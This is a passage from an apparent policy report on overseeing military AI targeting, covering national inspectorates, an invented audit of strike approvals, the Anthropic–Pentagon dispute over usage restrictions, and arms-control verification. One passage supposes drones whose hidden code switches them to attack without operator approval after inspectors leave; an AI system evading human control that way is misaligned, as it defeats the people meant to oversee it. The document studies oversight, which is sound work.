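| Body | Who appoints its head or members | Access to secrets | Power to block | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department inspector general | The president, with Senate consent | Very wide, but the defence secretary can halt some inquiries | None | Unclassified or redacted reports |
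| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The president, with Senate consent, for one 15-year term | Wide, with limits on intelligence matters | None | Most of its reports to Congress |
| Germany's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces | The Bundestag, for five years | Wide, but the defence minister can refuse for compelling reasons of secrecy | None | A yearly report |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, on senior judges' recommendation, for three years | Full access within the commissioner's remit | Can refuse surveillance warrants | A yearly report, from which the prime minister can remove secrets |
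| The Dutch TIB | The government, from parliament's nominations, for six years | Whatever it needs to judge a request | Can refuse the use of certain intelligence powers | A yearly report |
| The Dutch CTIVD | The government, from parliament's nominations, for six years | Direct access to the intelligence services' systems | Only over some cyber operations | Reports, with secret annexes |

The Pentagon's inspector general has the widest remit over military AI today. The office announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command selects and approves targets (Department of War [DoW] Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcements*, 2026). Two days later, it published an evaluation of the department's civilian-harm plan (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). In June it began a follow-up evaluation on AI recommendations, addressed to the head of research and engineering and the director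 of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, among others. The inspectors general of the department and the National Security Agency have also planned to examine AI in signals intelligence, according to Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*.

The office already examines targeting, civilian harm and AI, but in separate projects. To check a human-control pledge, it would need a permanent team that sampled strike records and tested whether officers notice bad recommendations. Congress would also have to narrow the defence secretary's power to halt an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence. Almost every targeting file contains such material, so the secretary could halt most inquiries that rely on these files, although the law requires notice to Congress each time. Congress could reasonably remove the power for inquiries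 into strikes more than 90 days old.

GAO can also review military AI, as it did for ten projects in October 2026. Its work is mostly requested by Congress or required by law, so Congress could order a yearly audit of targeting software and give GAO an explicit right to the logs. GAO would still need a standard to audit against, because KJZZ reported that the responsible-AI tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. GAO can report that a project ignored a memo, but the department can dismiss that finding more easily than a finding that a project violated an order.

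Germany's commissioner protects the basic rights of service members and helps the Bundestag oversee the armed forces. The commissioner can visit units unannounced, and any soldier can write to the office without telling a superior. An operator ordered to approve every AI recommendation could already complain to the office, since its remit covers the principles of military leadership as well as individual grievances. But the office has no special responsibility for AI and was not set up to investigate harm to foreign civilians. To cover targeting, the Bundestag would have to extend the mandate to decisions on the use of force, add software specialists, and stop the minister from withholding strike records. Currently, a minister who refuses to release a file must justify the refusal to the defence committee, which at least alerts legislators to an issue they can ask about.

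Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, leads a team of judges who review surveillance warrants. A minister signs each warrant, but in most cases it takes effect only after one of the judges approves it, an arrangement known as the double lock. The commissioner's inspectors also check afterwards how agencies used their powers. The commissioner's remit covers some Ministry of Defence surveillance, which can include AI that analyses the resulting data, but it does not cover air strikes. Parliament could adapt the double lock by requiring a minister and a judge to approve each new AI targeting system. The judges would need help from engineers and people with targeting experience, because they are not trained to assess whether a system's tests were realistic.

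The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB decides whether a minister's permission to use certain intrusive powers, such as hacking, was lawful, and the permission lapses if the TIB finds it unlawful. The CTIVD reviews what the services did and investigates complaints. Both bodies cover the military intelligence service, so their remit can include AI that it uses, but not an air force unit that acts on its intelligence. The CTIVD has already examined a related subject, in a 2016 report on military intelligence's contributions to targeting. To follow a recommendation from the analyst to the strike, it would also need the right to enter the operational headquarters.

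Australia offers evidence that an outside inspector can get information about secret AI. Its Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has reported on how the intelligence agencies use the technology. According to a brief in the collection by Erskine, the report found many agencies proactive in setting up AI governance boards and aware of bias in training data. The brief adds that agencies also need to discuss how accurate the tools are. An inspector of targeting software would have to ask about accuracy first, because an agency with an excellent governance board can still use a program that misidentifies targets.

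### Approval before use and audit afterwards

Outside approval of each attack would be far too slow. By 2024 the stated goal for Maven, the American targeting platform, was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each person, according to a Guardian report that Küsters and Conradie cite. These figures imply a team of 20. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Project Maven now claims to have accelerated targeting to 5,000 in a single day. If each approval took half an hour, the inspectorate would need more than 300 people on eight-hour shifts. Commanders could also blame the inspectorate for any mistake it had approved.

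Prior approval makes more sense for a whole system or a category of use, such as attacks on vehicles in open country. According to Just Security, software in early tests of Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An approving body with those results could have refused the software, or allowed it only in clear weather with an analyst checking every image. It could also have limited how many recommendations each analyst received per hour. Such an approval should expire after a year or a significant update, because the evidence behind it goes out of date.

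Random audit suits a large volume of decisions because the inspectors' workload depends on the size of the sample, not the number of strikes. It also shows whether a unit kept to the conditions of an earlier approval. But audits happen after the strikes, when the people hit may already be dead. A country would therefore need both approval to keep unsuitable systems out of use and audits to find out how people use the approved systems.

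The Dutch have argued about this balance for years. The intelligence services complained that needing the TIB's approval made it hard to follow hackers who moved quickly between servers. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of the control from the TIB to the CTIVD, which watches operations as they happen. The law also gave the CTIVD a new power to order the services to stop, though they can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the bill. His concern was reasonable, because a refusal has less effect once a service has already hacked a computer, but the later review that replaced some of the TIB's control is binding.

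A military inspectorate would need the same power to stop, subject to a political override. It could suspend one category of use, such as software recommendations to attack homes, for up to 14 days, while officers continued to choose such targets by other means. The defence minister could lift the suspension at once by signing a statement of reasons and sending it to the legislature. Elected civilians would keep control, but the minister could not quietly ignore an inspector's objection.

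Oversight would work better if different people approved and audited systems, as in the Netherlands. An official who approved a program may be reluctant to report later that it was a mistake. Britain gives both jobs to one commissioner, which makes it easier to share knowledge but creates this conflict. A small country with few specialists might accept the conflict and hire an outside reviewer for the systems that cause the most concern.

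### An invented inspection

Suppose a country sets up an inspectorate with these powers, and one of its military headquarters has approved 36,000 AI recommendations in three months. The headquarters sends the inspectorate a complete numbered list of these approvals, without details of the targets. The inspectors draw their sample only after they receive the list, so nobody can tidy the chosen files in advance. They take 200 decisions at random from the whole list and another 200 from attacks on homes, where a mistake is most likely to kill a family.

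The commander asks the inspectors to leave out six files because the operations are still under way. The law lets the commander postpone access for 30 days but not remove a file from the sample. The inspectors start on the other files while they wait for those six.

The inspectors read the records on the headquarters' own computers, in a secure room, and take no copies away. They first compare the log with the digital fingerprints that the unit filed with a court, to check that nobody has altered it. For each decision, they look at what the software recommended, what the officer opened and what the officer did. They also interview 12 operators without a superior in the room.

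Under one standing order, nobody may approve an attack on a home without an image less than 24 hours old. In 31 of the 200 home files, the newest image the officer opened was older than that. Several operators explain that an update in the fifth week moved the image's date to a second screen, which they rarely open when they are busy. The inspectors would have struggled to learn this from the log alone.

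The inspectorate sends its draft to the headquarters, which has three weeks to correct errors of fact. The headquarters replies that in nine of the 31 cases the officer was watching live drone video on another system. The inspectors confirm this from that system's records and reduce the count to 22, or 11%. This step makes the process fairer and the final figure much harder to dispute.

The ministry then asks the inspectorate to keep the 11% figure secret. The inspectors ask what an enemy could do with it, and the ministry has no convincing answer. The ministry has a better case for hiding the 24-hour limit, because an enemy could time its movements around that limit. The inspectors therefore report publicly that in 11% of the sampled attacks on homes, officers gave approval without an image as recent as their orders required. They also report that the update made the image's date harder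 to see, and that a breach of the order does not prove that an attack was unlawful. The defence committee receives a classified annex with the limit and the 22 files.

The minister has 30 days to answer each recommendation in public. He agrees to return the date to the main screen within two weeks. He rejects an hourly limit on the recommendations an operator may receive, saying it would be unworkable during a major attack. The inspectorate can't overrule him, but it draws a new sample six months later. If the figure has fallen to 2%, he was probably right that the screen was the main problem. If it is still 11%, the committee can ask him a precise question and has good reason to withhold some of the program's money.

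Existing institutions use most of these steps. A Dutch minister has six weeks to send a CTIVD report to parliament with a response. American agencies have 180 days to tell Congress what they have done about a GAO recommendation. The least familiar step is drawing a random sample of individual decisions to use force, which none of the six bodies is publicly known to do.

### Delay, leaks, knowledge and capture

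Military officers worry that outside checks will slow them down. This is a fair objection to requiring approval for individual attacks, but audits done afterwards take up operators' time without delaying strikes. Approving a new system can cause a real delay. In another brief in Erskine's collection, Osonde Osoba of the RAND Corporation imagines inefficient responsible-AI processes slowing a state's decisions so much that deterrence weakens. An emergency rule would reduce that risk. British ministers can issue some surveillance warrants urgently, but a judge must then decide within three working days whether to approve them. A military could likewise use an unapproved system in an emergency, provided that the inspectorate reviewed each use within days and published how often this happened, since the military might otherwise call every deployment an emergency.

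Leaks are also a concern, because each new reader of a secret file could disclose it. An inspectorate can reduce this risk by vetting its staff, logging which files they open and leaving the files at the headquarters. Intelligence inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands already handle similarly sensitive secrets. Keeping files inside the military does not guarantee their safety either. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared the timing of planned strikes in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app, in a group chat that mistakenly included a journalist.

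Too much secrecy can defeat the purpose of an inspection. The American privacy board must publish as much as the protection of classified information allows. Yet according to Just Security, one of its own members criticised it for not seeking declassification of its report on XKeyscore, a surveillance program. If the inspected ministry can delete any passage it dislikes, the public may learn only that an inspection took place. A security-cleared judge could settle disputes over deletions within a month, and the report could show how many passages the ministry removed.

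Civilian inspectors may misunderstand what they see in a military headquarters, for example by mistaking a well-prepared officer's quick approval for a careless one. The inspectorate should therefore hire former targeting officers, who should not inspect their old units, and let the headquarters comment on draft reports. Officers don't have all the relevant knowledge either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that oversight should look at how a system behaves and should draw on AI researchers. Its example is a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. An engineer who asked where the training images came from would probably suspect this problem, but an experienced officer might not. Britain's commissioner has a technology panel for such questions.

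Capture, in which inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect, is harder to prevent. Inspectors may work in the same building as a unit for years, rely on its goodwill for quick answers, and hope for a job with a defence supplier. Just Security argues that civil liberties offices inside agencies too often suffer from capture or are sidelined by agency leaders. Outside bodies face less risk, but the risk is greater if the ministry controls their budget or their staff's security clearances. Rotating inspectors between units, barring them from suppliers' jobs for a few years, and funding them through the legislature all offer some protection. Random sampling also helps because it stops a friendly inspector from choosing the easiest files.

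### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department, in short emails that cited changing priorities. A 2022 law, written to protect inspectors from sudden removal, required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither.

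Storch and seven other dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give the required written notice and dismiss them again after 30 days. The law could therefore delay the removal of an inspector general but not prevent it, and in this case the dismissals stood even without the required notice.

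The administration argued that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, because voters can remove a president who appoints bad inspectors but can't remove the inspectors themselves. That argument has some force for officials who make policy, but less for inspectors general, who can't give the military orders. Their job is to tell Congress and the department's leaders what has gone wrong, and it loses much of its value if those leaders can end their work whenever they dislike the findings.

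The inspector general's office kept working after the dismissals. In December 2025, under an acting head, it reported that Hegseth's use of Signal had created a risk to the mission and to American pilots. Its 2026 projects on AI and targeting also began after the dismissals. Formal independence therefore still had some value, because career staff, legal access to records and a duty to report all survived the loss of the person in charge. It is much harder to know whether a later inspector general has decided against a risky inquiry, because a decision not to investigate leaves almost no evidence.

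The president dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board within days of dismissing the inspectors general in January 2025. That left one member, too few for the board to do its main work. The proposed AI authority would copy the board's six-year terms, so Congress would have to add stronger protection against removal if it wanted the authority to outlast a change of president.

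The courts make stronger protection against dismissal difficult in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the president dismiss the head of a consumer finance agency only for specific causes. GAO's head, the comptroller general, is safer because only Congress can remove them, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes set out in law. But in 1986 the court ruled that, because Congress holds that power, it cannot give the comptroller general executive functions, which would almost certainly include ordering the military to suspend a targeting program.

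An American inspectorate inside the executive branch might have the power to block a system, but the president could probably dismiss its head. Inside the legislative branch, its head would have secure tenure but could only investigate and report. The legislative branch looks better for most inspections, because Congress can act on the findings by withholding money, but nobody else can easily produce honest findings if the inspectorate doesn't.

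Parliamentary systems have more freedom to combine the two. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner can refuse a minister's warrant, and in most circumstances the prime minister can remove the commissioner only if both Houses of Parliament agree. A government with a large majority might win that vote in the Commons, but it would have to defend the dismissal in public and then persuade the Lords, where governments often lack a majority. The commissioner's three-year renewable term creates a less visible risk, because the prime minister can decline to reappoint the commissioner when it ends. For a new inspectorate, a single long term like the comptroller general's would be safer.

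## Suppliers' contract terms and the courts

Some of the companies that sell language models, cloud storage and targeting platforms to armed forces restrict what a military may do with them. A president can dismiss an inspector but has no such power over a private company. In 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, drop its restrictions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the two have been in court since March.

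### How a supplier can limit military use

The simplest limit is a contract term, such as a ban on letting a model choose targets without human approval. If the military breaks the term, the supplier can object, decline to renew or, if the contract allows it, terminate. But many American federal contracts require the supplier to keep working until a dispute is over. Civilians harmed by a breach normally can't enforce the term, because they aren't parties to the contract.

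A supplier can also build a limit into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks them. This works poorly for enforcing human control, because a request to rank twelve buildings is worded the same way whether an officer will spend ten minutes on each building or send the list straight to a drone.

When a model runs on the supplier's servers, staff can monitor requests for misuse and close an account within minutes. A supplier that has delivered a copy to the military may only be able to withhold the next version. Withdrawal also achieves little if a competitor will take over the work. In 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven after thousands of employees protested, and the Department of Defense continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

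A supplier may see almost nothing of how its model is used once it runs on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version for national security users. After Anthropic provided the model to the department or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the program couldn't block anything. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could have learned of an officer's breach only from the department, a contractor or a leak. In Feaver's terms, a supplier in this position adds very little to the chance of detecting a breach.

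### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

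That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 then required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

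A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The dispute was therefore partly about who would interpret those words. Anthropic's restriction was also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. But the restriction apparently did not cover decision support, so officers could still use Claude to help rank targets for their own approval.

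Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

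Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began a day later, and Claude was still in use in the campaign. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

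The department's written case was a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that it had become hostile in the press. Michael later explained the approval claim by saying that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that account is accurate, the worry was reasonable, since a commander can't wait for a company to respond. But on 4 March, the day after the formal exclusion, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract that "we are very close here".

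### Two courts, two procurement laws

Anthropic challenged the exclusions in two courts because Congress had provided different routes of review. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the government, and had punished it without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the department had stopped arguing that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

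The law at issue in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that definition. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier and did not order it to keep using Claude.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends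 "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

Lin focused on the period after delivery, when Anthropic could do nothing, while the appeals court focused on what Anthropic could do earlier, when it trains the model. The department had a real concern, because a supplier with no access to a classified network can still deliver a model that refuses requests, but its evidence was weaker. One example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had declined some prompts, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model. The department also tests each version of Claude Gov before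 using it, although tests can miss a rare refusal.

The courts also described another piece of evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In the California case, no one disputed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei had then told the department he had no objection to it. The public rulings don't identify the operation, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic tried to limit it or only asked about it.

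In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not American companies that openly build restrictions into their products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

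On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

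Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the broader ban on business with Anthropic and most of the government-wide ban. A supplier that refuses the department's terms therefore risks losing its defence customers but, for now, not all its federal business.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and published part of the text. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this restriction is much weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood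 at signing, so its terms would not loosen if the department's coming update weakens the directive.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. It said it would provide the model only through the cloud, run its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances. Those employees might notice a misuse that Anthropic could not have seen, although the public doesn't know what they can inspect or whom they may tell. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but outsiders can't prove him wrong from the published terms.

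The table compares the terms. The Google and xAI entries rely on press reports, because neither company has published its full agreement.

| Company | General permission | Limit on weapons | Control the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the department rejected) | Most military uses | No lethal autonomous warfare | Training before delivery; no access to the model afterwards |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Cloud-only service, its own safety filters, cleared staff |
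| Google | Any lawful government purpose | The model should not serve autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly no right to veto lawful operations |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | None reported |

Google's reported wording, like the American human-control pledge, is weak because it relies on the word "appropriate". If the company can't veto a lawful operation, the department will usually decide what "appropriate" means. Some employees of Google and OpenAI nevertheless filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

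### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military customer, but only after journalists told it what to look for. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the recordings had helped identify bombing targets in Gaza.

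In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that Israeli forces used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a new review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said that Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

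Microsoft did not read the stored recordings, because it treats customers' content as private. Its reviewers used business records, such as the amount of storage the ministry had bought in the Netherlands. Such records can therefore confirm parts of a specific allegation even when the supplier can't see the content. A supplier is less likely to discover misuse from these records without an allegation, since an intelligence unit's large storage bill could have many innocent explanations.

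The withdrawal reduced Microsoft's involvement, but it is less clear that it reduced the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued. Still, the company cut off a military customer for breaking its terms, although no parliament or court had required it to.

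### Who should set the limits

Voters can't remove a company's chief executive the way they can remove a government whose military policy they dislike. Executives also see little of the intelligence behind an operation and may have commercial interests abroad. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Even people who agree with his decision may not want a private citizen making such decisions during a war.

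Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential software should not control its lawful military uses, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Having several suppliers with different rules would make the problem worse. If a targeting platform combined four companies' models, an officer might discover a conflict between their terms only when one of the models refused a request.

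A company may normally choose what it sells. An aircraft manufacturer tells an air force how much weight a wing can carry, and nobody regards this as a veto over military policy. Anthropic's case on autonomous warfare was largely a similar claim about the model's reliability. The department could answer it with test results, and the restriction would lose its justification once the model became reliable enough. Anthropic's case on surveillance rested more on a political judgment about what a democracy should do, which gives elected officials a stronger claim to decide.

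A supplier's terms may also be the only enforceable limit. A contract for "all lawful uses" permits whatever the law does not forbid, and no American statute generally requires a person to approve an attack. Congress had not passed the bills that the dispute helped to prompt. The department can rewrite its directive, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract. But suppliers can also change their minds. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

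The case against a supplier's veto is strongest during an operation and weakest before anyone signs a contract. Suppliers should be free to state their limits in advance, but should not add new ones halfway through a contract. If the government finds the limits unacceptable, it can buy from someone else. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the department could have done that, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that it had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines". That risk may justify removing Claude from critical systems, but not a ban on unrelated business with defence contractors. Such a ban would also discourage other suppliers from saying what their products can't do safely.

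### What courts can review

Anthropic could sue because it had the kind of injury that courts routinely consider. It stood to lose contracts, it knew who had excluded it, and the department had to give written reasons that a judge could compare with the evidence. The lawsuits also made public the negotiating emails, Michael's memo and what a supplier can see on a classified network. But neither court had to decide whether the department keeps people in control of its weapons.

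Even in a procurement case, judges may hesitate to interfere with the military. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial involvement in buying AI during a war. According to Steptoe, the court later held that it should resolve ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

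A person who challenges targeting faces much greater barriers. To have standing in an American federal court, they must show that the government has injured them or is about to. Someone who believes a program has marked them as a militant usually can't prove it, because the target list is secret. Relatives of a person killed in a strike can show an injury, but they may not be able to prove why the military chose the target, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the evidence. Judges may also refuse to decide the case under the political question doctrine, which leaves some decisions to the president and Congress.

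In August 2012, an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and Waleed bin Ali Jaber, a police officer. Their family asked the American courts to declare the strike unlawful and did not seek money. In June 2017, in *Jaber v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because deciding it would require judges to second-guess the executive's choice of target.

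Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one criticising the lack of oversight. She called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" The ruling did not depend on who or what had selected the target, so relatives would probably lose even if they showed that an officer had approved a software recommendation in five seconds.

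Suing the supplier is unlikely to work either. After USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's combat system. In 1992 another federal appeals court, in *Koohi v. United States*, agreed to decide the case but held that federal law protected both the government and the manufacturers from claims arising from combat. A company that supplies targeting software would probably rely on the same protection. Congress could narrow that protection for software the supplier knew was defective, which would give victims a way to obtain test results and internal warnings.

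Courts elsewhere may go further. Relatives of the men killed in Khashamir also sued Germany, because American drone operations relied on a relay station at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the substance of their complaint. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The relatives lost because the court did not find such a danger, but the test still applies when Germany lets another country use its territory for strikes.

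## International oversight and verification

A German court can rule on what Germany allows at Ramstein, but it can't send anyone to check how another country's officers approve strikes. States that promise to keep people in control therefore have to take each other's word for it unless they agree on verification, meaning ways for treaty parties to check each other's compliance. They would start with little information. Experts see no evidence yet that anyone has used a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which relays the news agency DPA. Activists report a few conflict-zone deployments of armed drones that can strike targets independently, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Outsiders often can't tell whether such a drone chose its own target, because public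 information does not always show how far a person took part in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

### Missiles and decisions

Arms inspectors have traditionally counted and measured objects. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let an inspector pick a missile at a base and count the warheads on it. Visits stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder case from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

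Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI offers no comparable measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods have not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

Suppose a state declares 500 attack drones and says that an operator must approve every strike, but a hidden code switches the drones to a mode in which they attack without approval. Inspectors can count the drones and watch one wait for approval, but they can't determine from this which mode a unit will use in a war. The state could also add the mode after the inspectors leave, through a software update that could reach all 500 drones overnight. A missile silo, by contrast, takes months to build, and satellites can see the work.

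The best evidence of human control is in a drone unit's records of its attacks. Those records also show what the drones' sensors can detect, how the unit fights and where its intelligence comes from, so even an honest government might refuse to show them to a rival.

### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each state declares its material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy would matter.

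International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections worked badly against states that hid nuclear activities. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site where inspectors were regularly checking its declared material. Governments responded with a voluntary protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. If the agency finds a breach, its 35-member board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. Those five are also the nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not require them to open their weapons to the IAEA. The agency's experience is therefore weak evidence of whether the strongest militaries would let inspectors examine how they use weapons.

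The work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer parallel to overseeing drones, because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. The convention allows chlorine for treating water, for example, but bans it in artillery shells. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants, and they watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in July 2023.

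The convention also allows challenge inspections. A party that suspects another of a breach can demand a short-notice inspection of any site on the other's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under "managed access", the host may cover secret equipment or log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

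No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that accused a rival and found nothing would look foolish, might expose its sources and could expect a challenge in return. States have preferred less confrontational methods. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples in England rather than request a challenge inspection of Russian laboratories.

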